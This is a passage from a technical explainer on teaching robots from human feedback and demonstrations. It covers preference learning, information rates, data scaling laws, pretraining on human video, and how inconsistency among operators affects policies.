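If the learner is considering two paths and assumes that trainers praise a right step nine times as often as a wrong one, praise for a step on only one of the paths multiplies the odds of that path over the other by nine. Going in circles might bring more praise, but the learner has no reason to do so because it uses praise only as evidence of which path is right.

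The simplest form of this model doesn't fit the virtual-dog results of MacGlashan and colleagues. Under the model, a trainer praises an action if it is part of the target behaviour, whatever the learner did earlier. But people praised the first step of the detour in a dog that had improved and criticized it in the others. Trainers apparently respond to progress as well as correctness, so a learner has to consider its own past behaviour to interpret their feedback.

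### Comparing two attempts

A trainer can also compare two attempts instead of deciding how much praise each deserves. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which was better. People could also call the clips equal or skip the pair. The researchers found that people's comparisons were more consistent than their absolute scores.

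A neural network r̂ learned to assign a reward to every step so that the better clip would have the higher total. If R₁ and R₂ are the two totals, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

P(1 ≻ 2) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

With equal totals, the probability is 50%. A lead of 1 raises it to 73% and a lead of 3 to 95%. Training minimizes −log P for the choices people made. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so that one careless answer about an obvious pair wouldn't distort the rewards. While people compared clips, a reinforcement learning program trained the policy to maximize the total predicted reward.

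This brings back the kind of sum that led to circling. The formula doesn't prevent circling, because adding the same constant to the reward for every step leaves the preference between two equally long clips unchanged. If a task ends when the robot succeeds, a positive constant rewards the robot for delaying success. Christiano and colleagues removed such endings from their tasks, mainly because an ending can reveal information about the goal. As in the continuous maze, this also meant that the agent could no longer lose future reward by finishing.

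People needed three to five seconds per comparison. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match reinforcement learning with the true reward. Seven Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, with more mixed results. Each experiment took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, without writing a reward for them, using 900 comparisons collected in less than an hour.

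Sometimes human judgement worked better than the coded reward. In a driving game, an agent trained on the score rarely overtook other cars by chance, so it had little to learn from. People favoured any progress towards overtaking, which gave an agent trained on their judgements more to learn from.

The teacher has to keep judging throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the beginning, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. The early clips hadn't included enough skilled play to show the difference between avoiding losing points and scoring them.

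The formula also assumes that people's mistakes are random. If a trainer consistently prefers fast movements to careful ones, the network will learn speed as part of the goal. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for this kind of learning, warns that not knowing a trainer's systematic biases can lead to poor estimates of what the trainer wants.

### Judgements on real robots

Learning from comparisons saves human time, but the robot still has to practise a lot. Warnell and colleagues say that Christiano's method needs around 10 million steps of practice, which took place in simulation. At the shirt-folding robot's 50 actions a second, this would take about 56 hours of nonstop movement, not counting resets.

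Recent work on real robots reduces this burden by starting with a policy already trained on demonstrations. The shirt-folding system then improves that policy using people's success labels. Jiang and colleagues apply preference learning to corrections, which on average beat copying when operators took over early. Their loss has the same form as Christiano's formula, but it replaces each clip's total reward with a measure of how well the policy reproduces the sequence of actions. The preference therefore changes the policy directly, with no separate reward model for the robot to exploit.

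The operators didn't have to judge clips afterwards, but they had to be able to control the robot, so this method loses one of the main advantages of praise and blame.

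## Budgeting the trainer's time

In an hour, a trainer can judge attempts, press praise and blame buttons, or record demonstrations. These methods convey very different amounts of information, but more information doesn't always produce a better policy. The number of hours a robot needs depends mainly on how much each hour adds to what it could already have learned from earlier ones.

### What an hour can convey

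Turing argued in 1950 that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information the pupil receives can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. He gave the example of a child who has to discover the text of a poem through Twenty Questions, with a blow for every "no", and would be very sore by the end.

Information theory makes this more precise. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If "yes" has probability p, the average information per answer is

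h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A yes-or-no answer from the trainer gives the learner 1 bit of information on average if the learner expects "yes" with probability p = 0.5, 0.47 bits if p = 0.9 and only 0.08 bits if p = 0.99, because an answer the learner could have predicted adds little.

The shirt-folding robot can make 18 full-length attempts in an hour, so a trainer who labels each one as a success or a failure supplies at most 18 bits of information. An hour of labelling becomes less informative as the robot improves, providing about 8 bits when the robot succeeds 90% of the time and about 1.5 bits at 99%.

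Under Turing's rule, a trainer who presses a praise or blame button every two seconds supplies at most 1,800 bits an hour. The rule is slightly too strict, because silence can also be a signal. A trainer who chooses freely between praise, blame and silence every two seconds could convey up to 2,850 bits an hour. Real trainers convey less. If 70% of the presses are praise, roughly the share that Thomaz and Breazeal observed, 1,800 presses carry at most about 1,590 bits, and fewer still if each press tends to repeat the one before.

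An hour of teleoperation produces about 2.5 million numbers, with 14 joint and gripper targets sent 50 times a second. Most of them add almost no information, because human motion is smooth and slow compared with 50 commands a second, and several joints usually move together. A joint that has been turning steadily, for example, will almost certainly turn by about the same amount in the next fiftieth of a second.

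Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate how much information people's actions contain. They count the different actions a person could have chosen and ignore variation that makes no difference to the task, such as how hard a typist hits a key. A fast typist writes two words a second, or about ten letters. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits a second.

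Their other examples range from about 5 bits a second for memorizing binary digits to 30–50 for recognizing objects. Laboratory movement tasks fall in between, at 10 to 12. Guiding a gripper is probably more like moving a pointer to a target than like typing. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured about 5 to 6 bits a second for people using a mouse.

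At 10 bits a second, an hour of demonstration conveys 36,000 bits. That is 20 times the most that 1,800 button presses can convey and 2,000 times the most that 18 success labels can. However, it is only one bit for every 70 numbers in the recording.

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the 10-bit estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover after tripping, and that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate". He accepts the estimate for conscious tasks, as does the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who suggests in Scientific American that there may be no way around the limit through neural engineering.

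A robot's policy has to learn the movements that a practised person makes without deciding to. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, describes someone solving a Rubik's cube, who makes only a few decisions a second about which face to turn. Each turn also requires the person to place the fingers, steady the grip and correct by touch, but none of this counts towards the 10 bits a second. So 36,000 bits is a reasonable estimate of the choices in an hour of demonstration, but the total a robot could usefully learn from that hour may be much larger.

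### Why more bits don't always teach more

The simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips needed 900 human comparisons between video clips. If each was a plain choice between two clips, people supplied at most 900 bits, the same amount as 90 seconds of demonstration at 10 bits a second. This was enough because the robot worked out how to move by practising in simulation, and people only had to indicate which movements looked more like a backflip.

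Demonstrations contain a lot of information that the policy doesn't need. A pointless tug at a sleeve takes about as many bits to describe as a useful one. The hundredth recording of the same shirt on the same table takes as many as the first, though by then the policy could have predicted nearly all of it.

Language, which Turing also wanted teachers to use, can let a teacher convey more with a few bits. Zheng and Meister put speech at about 13 bits a second for a presentation, which is hardly faster than typing. But as Jiang points out, a short sentence can convey a lot when speaker and listener already share the background. "Fold it with the collar up" has 26 characters, or about 26 bits, and takes two seconds to say. A vision-language-action model that has learned what a collar is could use that instruction at once, while one that hasn't might need hundreds of success labels to learn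 the same requirement.

Counting bits therefore shows which teaching methods convey too little information to work alone, but not how many hours of demonstration are enough. To find that out, researchers have to train policies on different amounts of data and measure how well the policies perform.

### Variety before repetition

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports the most careful test of this kind on real robots. The researchers recorded over 40,000 demonstrations with handheld grippers and ran the resulting policies more than 15,000 times. In one of the two main tasks, the robot picked up a bottle, held it over a mug as if pouring, and set it down on a coaster. In the other, it put a computer mouse on a mouse pad, facing forward. Testers gave each step up to 3 points, and the researchers rescaled the total so that a perfect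 attempt scored 1. Every test used objects or places that were not in the training data.

Variety helped much more than repetition. When the place stayed the same, training on 8 different objects was enough for a score above 0.8 with new objects, and 32 raised it above 0.9. New places were harder to handle than new objects. The researchers then varied both by recording in 32 places with a different object in each. Performance kept improving as they added places, but more demonstrations stopped helping at about 50 per place, or 400 in total for 8 places, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32.

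Once the researchers had 16 places, recording demonstrations with four objects in each was no better than using one. They therefore recommend visiting as many places as possible and recording 50 demonstrations with one new object in each.

Four people followed this recipe to collect data for two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger, in one afternoon. The resulting policies succeeded 87.5% and 90% of the time, respectively, in eight new places, though the rates varied considerably from place to place. Both tasks are short and need only one arm. A long task with two arms may well need more than 50 demonstrations per place.

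Physical Intelligence found a similar benefit from variety with π0.5, a model for household robots. The company had about 400 hours of data from the mobile robots it was testing, plus data from other robots, including stationary arms in many other homes. The full model followed instructions 86% of the time. When trained without the data from the other homes, it did so 66% of the time, even though all of that data came from different kinds of robots than the one tested.

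### How far ahead the curves can predict

Lin and colleagues describe the benefit of variety with a power law:

Y = βX^α

Here Y is the gap between the policy's score and a perfect score of 1, X is the number of objects, places or pairs, and α is a negative exponent. Taking logarithms gives log Y = log β + α log X, so the data should form a straight line on a log-log plot. Halving the gap takes four times as many pairs if α = −0.5, 5.7 times as many if α = −0.4, and 3.2 times as many if α = −0.6.

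For the mouse task, the policy scored 0.933 with 32 pairs, so the gap was 0.067. Lin and colleagues predict from their fitted curve that a score of 0.99 would require 1,191 pairs. This implies an exponent of about −0.53. Starting from the 32-pair result, the number of pairs for any other exponent is

X = 32 × (0.067 / 0.01)^(1/|α|)

The table assumes 50 demonstrations per pair and 30 seconds for each one, including the time to put the mouse back.

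| Exponent | Pairs needed | Demonstrations | Recording time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 3,700 | 186,000 | 1,550 |
| −0.5 | 1,440 | 72,000 | 600 |
| −0.6 | 760 | 38,000 | 320 |

The exponent is uncertain because the researchers fitted each curve to only six points, and changing it by 0.1 can double or halve the budget. The starting score is also uncertain because it is an average over only eight places. With an exponent of −0.53, the prediction would be about 370 pairs if the true gap at 32 pairs were one standard error smaller, and about 2,450 if it were one standard error larger.

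Some errors may also remain however much data the team collects, for instance because the gripper can't hold a very flat mouse. If such errors lower the policy's score by 2%, no number of pairs would bring it to 0.99. Lin and colleagues recognize this possibility but have too few data points to estimate the size of the effect. A team planning its own budget could use such a curve to decide whether to double its data, but a prediction for 37 times as much is little more than a guess.

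### Spending the hours on pretraining

At 600 hours for one short task, teaching a robot a thousand tasks separately would be impractical. Most developers instead pretrain one large model on recordings of many tasks, hoping that each new task will then need only a little additional data.

In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), mostly at Nvidia, tested this by pretraining vision-language-action models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of first-person video of people working in homes, shops and workshops. Software estimated the wrist and finger movements in each frame. They then trained each model on robot demonstrations of five difficult tasks, such as separating one card from a deck or moving liquid with a syringe. Each task had 100 demonstrations, except for rolling up a shirt, which had 20. Average task completion, which includes partial credit, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video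 to 0.71 with 20,000.

The models' error in predicting human movements in new videos followed a simple formula:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln D

D is presumably in thousands of hours, although the researchers define it as the number of hours. If D were in hours, the formula would give a negative squared error above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible. Each doubling of the data reduces the error by about 0.002.

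Zheng and colleagues see no evidence of diminishing returns in these results, which is true per doubling of hours but not per hour. If task completion also rose evenly with each doubling, it rose by about 0.09 from 1,000 to 2,000 hours and by the same amount from 10,000 to 20,000, which took ten times as many extra hours. The formula must also fail at some point, since it predicts zero error at about 3 million hours.

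It is less clear whether prediction error is a good guide to robot performance. In EgoScale, the two were closely correlated as the data grew, but Lin and colleagues found that their policies' prediction errors often did not match their scores on the robot. The results may differ because EgoScale compared versions of one model trained on very different amounts of data, and almost any measure should improve over such a range. A team choosing between two similar policies still has to test them on the robot.

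Generalist has taken this approach furthest. In its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, models with more pretraining succeeded more often after training on the same 5.6 hours of task data. GEN-0 was pretrained on 270,000 hours of data. The next model, GEN-1, was pretrained on over 500,000 hours, none of it robot data, and then needed about one hour of robot data for each result. Generalist says that GEN-1 matched GEN-0 on some tests with a tenth of the task data. The Robot Report gives GEN-1's success rate as 99%, compared with 64% for earlier models, but adds that it can't do every task and that some jobs need a success rate above 99%.

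The most recent version can sometimes learn from a single recording. In Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, the model receives one demonstration as part of its input and imitates it without further training. On ten short tasks, such as twisting the lid off a jar, it succeeded 59% of the time. This rose to 83% after a brief round of training on five minutes of data per task, or about 50 demonstrations.

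These results greatly reduce the hours a customer has to spend on each new task, but not necessarily the total hours of recording. Suppose the step from GEN-0 to GEN-1 cut the data for a typical task from 5.6 hours to 0.6. At 5 hours saved per task, it would take 46,000 tasks to offset the extra 230,000 hours of pretraining data. The extra pretraining could be worthwhile much sooner, because recording without a robot is cheaper and because GEN-1 also became more reliable, which extra task data might never have achieved.

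### Matching human recordings to the robot

Human recordings don't help every robot equally. Punamiya, Kareer and colleagues tested this in *EgoVerse* with three different two-armed robots in several laboratories. They had 150 to 300 robot demonstrations for each task, and trained some policies on these alone and others on a mixture of robot demonstrations and first-person video of people doing the same tasks in many places.

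The video improved performance by up to 30% on most robots and tasks, in both familiar and new settings. But one robot got worse at putting groceries in a bag. The researchers suspect the robot's build forced its operators to use a different technique from the people in the video, so the two sets of examples conflicted.

They then tested increasing amounts of video. Some of their recordings were "aligned", meaning that people did the task in the same setting as the robot. Eight hours of varied video alone brought no significant gain, and neither did aligned recordings alone. Combining two hours of each improved performance, which kept improving as they increased the varied video to eight hours. The aligned recordings seem to let the policy connect human movements with the robot's own, so that it can also use the varied video.

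EgoScale supports this with a much larger dataset. After pretraining, Zheng and colleagues trained their model on about 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot data, covering 344 tabletop tasks that both people and the robot had performed with the same camera arrangement. The model could then learn to fold a shirt from a single robot demonstration, scoring 0.88 out of 1, and to unscrew water bottles, scoring 0.55. Versions that lacked either the large-scale pretraining or the matched human and robot data failed.

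The training took more work than a single demonstration, because the researchers also supplied 100 aligned human demonstrations for the shirt and another 100 for each of three bottles. The approach reduced the trainers' time on the robot more than their total time.

For a team with a fixed budget, it makes sense to record a few hours in the robot's own setting first and spend most of the rest on varied recordings. In a controlled experiment on folding clothes, Punamiya and colleagues found that, beyond a moderate amount of data, recording in new places reduced prediction error more than recording longer in the same ones. They measured this only on human recordings, so the benefit for a robot could differ, but the result agrees with what Lin and colleagues saw on real robots.

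### How much data exists

Recordings of robots are scarce compared with recordings of people. Ye and colleagues combined six families of robot datasets, some of them simulated, into about 972,000 recordings that average 38 seconds. The RoboMIND dataset has 107,000 robot demonstrations of 479 tasks, which would total about 1,100 hours if they also averaged 38 seconds.

| Collection | Source of the recordings | Hours |
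|---|---|---|
| Punamiya and colleagues | First-person video | 1,362 |
| ABC-130K | Robots | 3,500 |
| Ye and colleagues | Robots and simulation | 10,208 |
| Zheng and colleagues | First-person video | 20,854 |
| Xiaomi | Handheld grippers | 100,000 |
| Nvidia's GR00T 2 | Video | Over 400,000 |
| Generalist's GEN-1 | People, without robots | Over 500,000 |

The state-funded centre in Wuhan would need almost 14 years to produce 500,000 usable hours. Recordings of people can accumulate much faster, and one data company reportedly collects 160,000 hours of video a month. *EgoDex* (2025), a set of first-person videos with precise measurements of every finger joint, describes its method as "passively scalable" because people could wear the headset during their normal activities. For now, developers mostly pay people to perform chosen tasks, because much of what people ordinarily do offers little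 that a robot could learn to do with its hands.

Even these numbers are small compared with the text that language models learn from. In a 2025 article in *Science Robotics*, the roboticist Ken Goldberg called the difference a "100,000-year data gap", because a person would need about that long to read the text used to train a large language model. At 24 hours a day, that is 876 million hours, about 1,750 times as long as GEN-1's pretraining data.

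One reply is that many people can record at once, which shortens the time needed. At 160,000 hours a month, one company would need about 456 years to record 876 million hours, but a hundred such companies could do it in less than five. At 100 yuan an hour for raw video, the recordings would cost around 88 billion yuan, or $13 billion, which the largest technology companies could afford. Keeping the recordings varied and usable would be harder, since companies already discard much of the video they buy.

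Robots may also not need so much data. GEN-1 does some tasks with 99% success after training on less than a thousandth of that time. A vision-language-action model starts from a network that has already learned from text and images, so nobody has to teach it what a shirt is. Goldberg himself thinks conventional engineering can close the gap by making robots useful enough to gather data while they work.

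The 100,000 years are best read as a comparison of amounts of data, not as an estimate of what a robot needs. An hour of reading and an hour of folding shirts don't teach the same things, and no one has yet shown how many hours of training a robot would need to work in any home. But the comparison does make it very unlikely that teleoperation alone could ever give robots as much data as language models have, so teams that depend on it have more reason to use each hour well.

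### Asking only when the answer matters

A trainer may save time by skipping questions whose answers the learner can predict. Under the formula for h(p), a label supplies 1 bit when the attempt has an even chance of success, but only 0.47 bits when such attempts succeed nine times out of ten.

However, an answer can be unpredictable without being useful. If trainers pass a cup on the left as often as on the right, asking which way to go will always produce a surprising answer, but the robot learns nothing that would help it. A common remedy is to train several copies of a network on the same data, have each predict the probability p of an answer, and calculate

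I = h(average of p) − average of h(p)

If two copies both predict 0.5, I is 0 because their predictions match, and the trainer needn't answer. If one predicts 0.1 and the other 0.9, the average is again 0.5, but I is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. At least one of these predictions must be wrong, and the trainer's answer would help show which. HIL-UMI's rule for when to record a new demonstration is based on similar reasoning.

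The evidence for this method is mixed. Christiano and colleagues, who taught the backflip, chose to show the trainer the clips on which several copies of their reward model disagreed most. On some tasks, this worked worse than choosing clips at random. Disagreement is only a rough estimate of how useful an answer will be, and it is often highest for the strangest clips.

A policy can also be wrong with high confidence. If every demonstration shows shirts with the collar facing down, all copies of the network will predict folding them that way, so the software will never prompt the trainer about it. A team that uses selective questions should therefore keep some randomly chosen ones as a check.

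### One trainer for many robots

A trainer who corrects a robot as it works spends most of the time watching, as the operators did by the end of Ai and colleagues' mug-hanging experiment. If robots could signal when they needed help, one person could supervise several.

Suppose each robot needs the operator 12% of the time, about as often as in that experiment, and independently of the others. Five robots would then keep the operator busy 60% of the time, and at any moment there would be an 11% chance that at least two needed help. With eight robots, the operator would be busy 96% of the time, the chance of such an overlap would rise to 25%, and robots would often have to wait. Early in training, when a robot may need help 35% of the time, two robots already overlap as often as five do later. A team might start with one operator per robot and add robots as the policy improves.

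This calculation leaves out the time an operator needs to read an unfamiliar screen and understand what has gone wrong. It also holds only if the robot can recognize trouble and wait safely. For example, an arm can stop for a minute while holding a shirt but not while pouring coffee.

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to decide when a robot should ask for help. The software requests it when a situation is unlike the training data or when it predicts the attempt will probably fail, and the team sets how often it may interrupt. Ten people used it to supervise three simulated robots while also doing a separate concentration task. Both the people and the robots got more done than with earlier methods.

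Fleets help even more when the trainer only has to judge results. One robot produces 18 attempts an hour, which leaves the person labelling them waiting most of the time. If that person can judge an attempt in five seconds from a photograph of the finished stack, they can label 720 attempts an hour, enough for 40 robots. The limit rises from 18 bits an hour to 720. But someone still has to put the shirts back in 40 baskets, and with an attempt ending every five seconds, that could easily take more people than the labelling.

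### Labelling video with a model

An hour of a trainer's time is also more useful if software can learn from it how to label recordings that other people have already made. *Video PreTraining* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, OpenAI, 2022) showed this by training a program to play the video game Minecraft. The internet has a huge number of videos of people playing the game, but they don't include the players' key presses and mouse movements.

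The researchers paid people to play for about 2,000 hours while software recorded the screen and the controls. They used these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers which action the player took at a given moment from the frames before and after it. Inferring a past action is much easier than deciding what to do next. If a door is closed in one frame and open in the next, the player must have pressed the key that opens doors, whatever their reason for opening it.

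The model then labelled about 70,000 hours of online video, and a policy learned from those labels by behaviour cloning. This gave 35 hours of labelled video for each hour of paid play. The policy learned to chop down trees and turn the wood into planks and a crafting table. With further training by reinforcement learning, it could sometimes make a diamond pickaxe, which takes skilled players more than 20 minutes.

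Minecraft suits this method unusually well because every player uses the same controls as the program. Video of a person working in a kitchen is harder to use, because human joints differ from a robot's and estimates of hand movements from ordinary video are noisy. Zheng and colleagues therefore added 829 hours of video from EgoDex, in which a headset tracked the hands accurately.

Results also depend on what the labels describe. When Zheng and colleagues pretrained a model only on wrist movements, it did poorly on all their tasks, often closing the hand too early or holding tools too loosely. Fingertip labels worked better on some tasks, but small errors in fingertip position could turn into impossible finger poses on the robot. Labels for every finger joint gave the most consistent results, so the labels that were easiest to produce did not make the best use of 20,000 hours of other people's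 work.

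## Measuring and reducing inconsistency among trainers

A large set of demonstrations usually comes from many trainers, who differ in skill, speed and habits. When they act differently in the same situation, the policy has to learn from conflicting examples.

### How disagreement enters a policy

If half the trainers steer a gripper 10 cm to the left of a bottle and half steer it 10 cm to the right, a policy trained on squared error averages the two and steers into the bottle. Even if 70% of the trainers go right, the policy steers only 4 cm to the right and may still hit the bottle.

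A policy that can represent both choices avoids averaging them, but it may choose again with each new prediction. If it makes four predictions before the gripper is clearly on one side, and each is independently as likely to be left as right, all four agree only one time in eight. Otherwise the gripper wavers in front of the bottle. Longer action chunks reduce the number of times the policy has to choose, and a policy with memory can continue toward the side it chose first.

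Statisticians split this kind of variation into two parts:

Var(a | o) = E[Var(a | o, trainer)] + Var(E[a | o, trainer])

The first term is the variation within each trainer's actions for the same observation o, averaged over trainers. The second is the variation between the trainers' typical actions. If each trainer keeps to one side of the bottle and strays from his or her usual path by about 1 cm, the variance is 1 cm² within trainers and 100 cm² between them. If every trainer alternates between left and right, the pooled recordings look the same, but all 101 cm² is within trainers. Telling the policy who is demonstrating would help in the first case but not in the second, where the trainers would need a rule about which side to take.

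The same trainer performs differently with practice and with fatigue. The ten beginners who used the suitcase system of Myers and colleagues got steadily faster over ten attempts at passing toy fruit between the arms, so one person's first and last demonstrations differ. In *Smooth Operator* (2026), 18 people controlled a robot hand through gloves, and the statistical analysis had to allow for both learning and fatigue. In *Adaptor* (2026), Liu, Yin and colleagues attribute differences between trainers to experience and routine. These differences can be large even on one robot. One of the three mug-hanging operators at first took control twice as much as the others.

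### Six operators and two kinds of policy

For years, the standard data on this question came from robomimic, a benchmark released with *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021). Six operators each recorded 50 demonstrations per task on several simulated tasks. Two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced. In the Square task, a robot arm places a square nut over a rod. In the Can task, it moves a drinks can from one bin to another.

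The researchers compared a policy that receives only the current observation with one that also remembers recent observations.

| Demonstrations of Square | Number | Success without memory (%) | Success with memory (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced pair | 100 | 22.0 | 39.3 |
| Experienced pair | 100 | 58.7 | 66.0 |
| Both pairs | 200 | 46.7 | 73.3 |
| A single experienced operator | 200 | 78.7 | 84.0 |

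Adding the inexperienced pair's demonstrations to the experienced pair's made the policy without memory worse and the policy with memory better, so whether inconsistent data does harm depends partly on the policy. Both policies did best when trained on the single operator's data, although that operator may have been more skilled as well as more consistent.

The policy with memory also had an output that could represent several possible actions. When Mandlekar and colleagues replaced this with a single predicted action, success on the data from six operators fell considerably, including by 58% of its original value on a task where two arms hand over a hammer. Pan and colleagues found much weaker evidence for representing several actions when they compared flow matching with regression, perhaps because few of the benchmarks they used mixed so many operators.

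### How many unskilled demonstrations replace a skilled one

Success rates from equal numbers of demonstrations show which operators are better, but not how many more demonstrations a team would need from the weaker operators to get the same result. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a data multiple, the ratio of the number of demonstrations needed from one source to the number needed from another for the same success rate. The paper uses the robomimic recordings from the two experienced and two inexperienced operators, here called skilled and unskilled.

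They trained policies on 12 to 100 demonstrations, then plotted the log-odds of success against the logarithm of the number of demonstrations, N:

log(success rate / failure rate) = c + β log N

Each source has its own c, but all sources share the slope β, so their lines are parallel. The horizontal distance between two lines is the logarithm of the data multiple. In one repetition, the distance was 0.73, which gives a multiple of e^0.73, or about 2.07. The researchers averaged over 24 repetitions. The unskilled operators' line was actually a little flatter, so their multiple probably grows somewhat with the size of the dataset.

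On Square, the unskilled operators' multiple was 1.55 when the robot had 25 seconds per attempt, robomimic's usual limit, and 1.11 when the same policies had 100 seconds. The longer limit raised the success rate from 35% to 52% for policies trained on 100 unskilled demonstrations, but only from 55% to 57% for those trained on 100 skilled ones.

The policies had learned to be slow from their trainers. Unskilled demonstrations lasted 1.93 times as long as skilled ones on average, and 13 of the 100 also ran past 25 seconds. Hesitation explains little of this, because the ratio was still 1.81 after the researchers removed the near-stationary steps. Among successful attempts with a single grasp, policies trained by unskilled operators took 1.95 times as long to place the nut after grasping it as policies trained by skilled ones, and the ratio for the operators themselves was 1.74. So on Square,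 unskilled operators mostly taught the policies to succeed more slowly, which counts as failure only under a strict time limit.

On Can, the multiple fell only from 1.88 to 1.61. The policies trained by unskilled operators were slow here too, but late successes made up 14% of their total, compared with 33% on Square with 100 demonstrations. Most of their extra failures on Can were attempts that still hadn't succeeded after 100 seconds, so a longer limit can't remove them. A team therefore can't assume a multiple from one task will apply to another, even with the same four operators.

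### Why a mixture is worth less than its parts

If every demonstration kept its value in a mixture, a half-and-half set would have a multiple k given by

1/k = 0.5 + 0.5/1.55 = 0.82

This gives k = 1.22, but the measured multiple was 1.37. The mixture needed 13% more demonstrations than expected from the two groups' separate values, with a 95% interval of 6% to 21%. The table shows how many demonstrations are needed to match 40 skilled ones.

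| Source of the demonstrations | 25-second limit | 100-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled operators | 40 | 40 |
| Unskilled operators | 62 | 44 |
| Half and half, as predicted | 49 | 42 |
| Half and half, as measured | 55 | 48 |

The gap between the groups changed with the time limit, but the 13% excess stayed nearly the same at every limit from 20 to 200 seconds. With 100 demonstrations and a 100-second limit, the mixture did worse (47%) than unskilled demonstrations alone (52%). A weighted average of the two groups' values could not fall below both, so the two sets of demonstrations must interfere with each other.

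Training normally draws more examples from longer recordings, so unskilled operators, whose recordings were longer, supplied 66% of the examples in the mixture. To check whether this caused the excess, Guo and colleagues trained more policies with every demonstration weighted equally. The excess was 14%, compared with 15% for policies with the usual weighting in the same experiment. They suggest that differences in the operators' speed could be responsible. If a fast and a slow operator reach the same position, the same observation is followed by two different sequences of actions.

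Combining demonstrations from different operators seems to hurt results even when all the operators are skilled. With 40 demonstrations, a set from both skilled operators needed about 40% more than their individual results predicted. Pairs of one skilled and one unskilled operator showed no clear loss beyond that of the skilled pair.

Operators with the same label, "skilled" or "unskilled", also differed widely. Compared with the average skilled operator working alone, the two unskilled operators had multiples of 1.41 and 2.53. One operator rated adequate in robomimic had a multiple of 1.58, so this person's demonstrations were less useful than those of the better unskilled operator. These individual figures come from only three repetitions, and the whole study covers just four main operators and two simulated tasks. Its policies received the objects' exact positions instead of camera images.

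### What an unskilled hour is worth

On Square with a 25-second limit, a team needs 1.55 unskilled demonstrations for each skilled one, and each takes 1.93 times as long to record. Unskilled operators therefore need about three times the hours, so hiring them saves money only if their hourly pay is below

1 / (1.55 × 1.93) = 0.33

of a skilled operator's. If skilled operators earn $30 an hour, the break-even wage is $10. With a 100-second limit, it rises to 47% of the skilled wage, or about $14.

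The break-even wage for unskilled demonstrators is lower if a team already has 40 skilled demonstrations and wants to add 40 unskilled ones. The combined 80 are worth 80 / 1.37 = 58.4 skilled demonstrations, so the new ones add the equivalent of only 18.4. At 25 seconds, the break-even wage is then 24% of the skilled wage.

These figures count only recording time. If resetting the scene takes both skilled and unskilled operators as long as a skilled demonstration, the first figure rises from 33% to 44% under Guo and colleagues' formula. But unskilled operators may also spoil more attempts, which would lower the figure.

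Unskilled demonstrations that a team already has are worth keeping. In all four of Guo and colleagues' comparisons, adding them to an equal number of skilled ones raised success, even though they were poor value at equal pay.

### Scoring demonstrations for consistency

Some teams try to keep only the best demonstrations. To do so automatically, they need a score that recognises good data before training. Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, propose DemInf, which uses the mutual information between states S and actions A:

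I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S)

H(A) is the variety of actions in the whole dataset, and H(A | S) is the variety that remains once the state is known. In the bottle example, suppose the trainers always choose the side with more room, and that this is the left side in half the cases. H(A) is then 1 bit because the two actions are equally common, but H(A | S) is 0 because the state determines which one the trainers choose, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If trainers choose at random, both terms are 1 bit and the mutual information is 0. It is also 0 if they always go left, even when there is no room there, because both terms are then 0. The mutual information is therefore high when trainers respond to the situation in a predictable way.

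DemInf estimates the mutual information between observations and actions from a few hundred demonstrations. It compresses each observation and short action sequence into a few numbers, then examines how closely neighbouring examples match in each. It averages the result over each demonstration instead of filtering individual steps, because the exact moment when a gripper should close is hard to predict, and a step-by-step filter might remove the grasp while keeping the easy approach.

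In tests with camera images, filtering with DemInf beat training on all the data by over 10% on Can and was the only method that improved results on Square. On a real robot, it helped with loading a dish rack, but a policy trained on all the data did slightly better at putting a pen in a cup. Hejna and colleagues deliberately made half of the demonstrations for these two real-robot tasks bad, which makes filtering easier than it would be with ordinary operators. They also warn that DemInf can favour long pauses, since a robot standing still is very predictable.

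Smoothness is a simpler criterion. *Learning from the Best* (2026) presents a theoretical argument that filtering by smoothness can reduce the variation in actions for the same situation. On the hammer task, it reports 16% higher success with 50 of the 300 demonstrations. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) instead ranks demonstrations by their spectral power, which should reveal inefficient control. But Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CuraEval*, prove that this score is

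W = T² × (average squared distance of the gripper from the origin)

where T is the number of time steps. Shuffling the positions into a random order would leave W unchanged, so it can't measure smoothness. Since the average distance hardly varies within a task, the score mostly measures length. On Square, it selected exactly the same 150 demonstrations as choosing the shortest half.

*Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026) concludes that scores computed from actions alone miss the structural defects that damage policies. Choosing a separate score for each phase of a task doesn't solve the problem either. In *Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help* (2026), this was the worst of three strategies on two of the three tasks and the best on none.

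### Scoring demonstrations by their results

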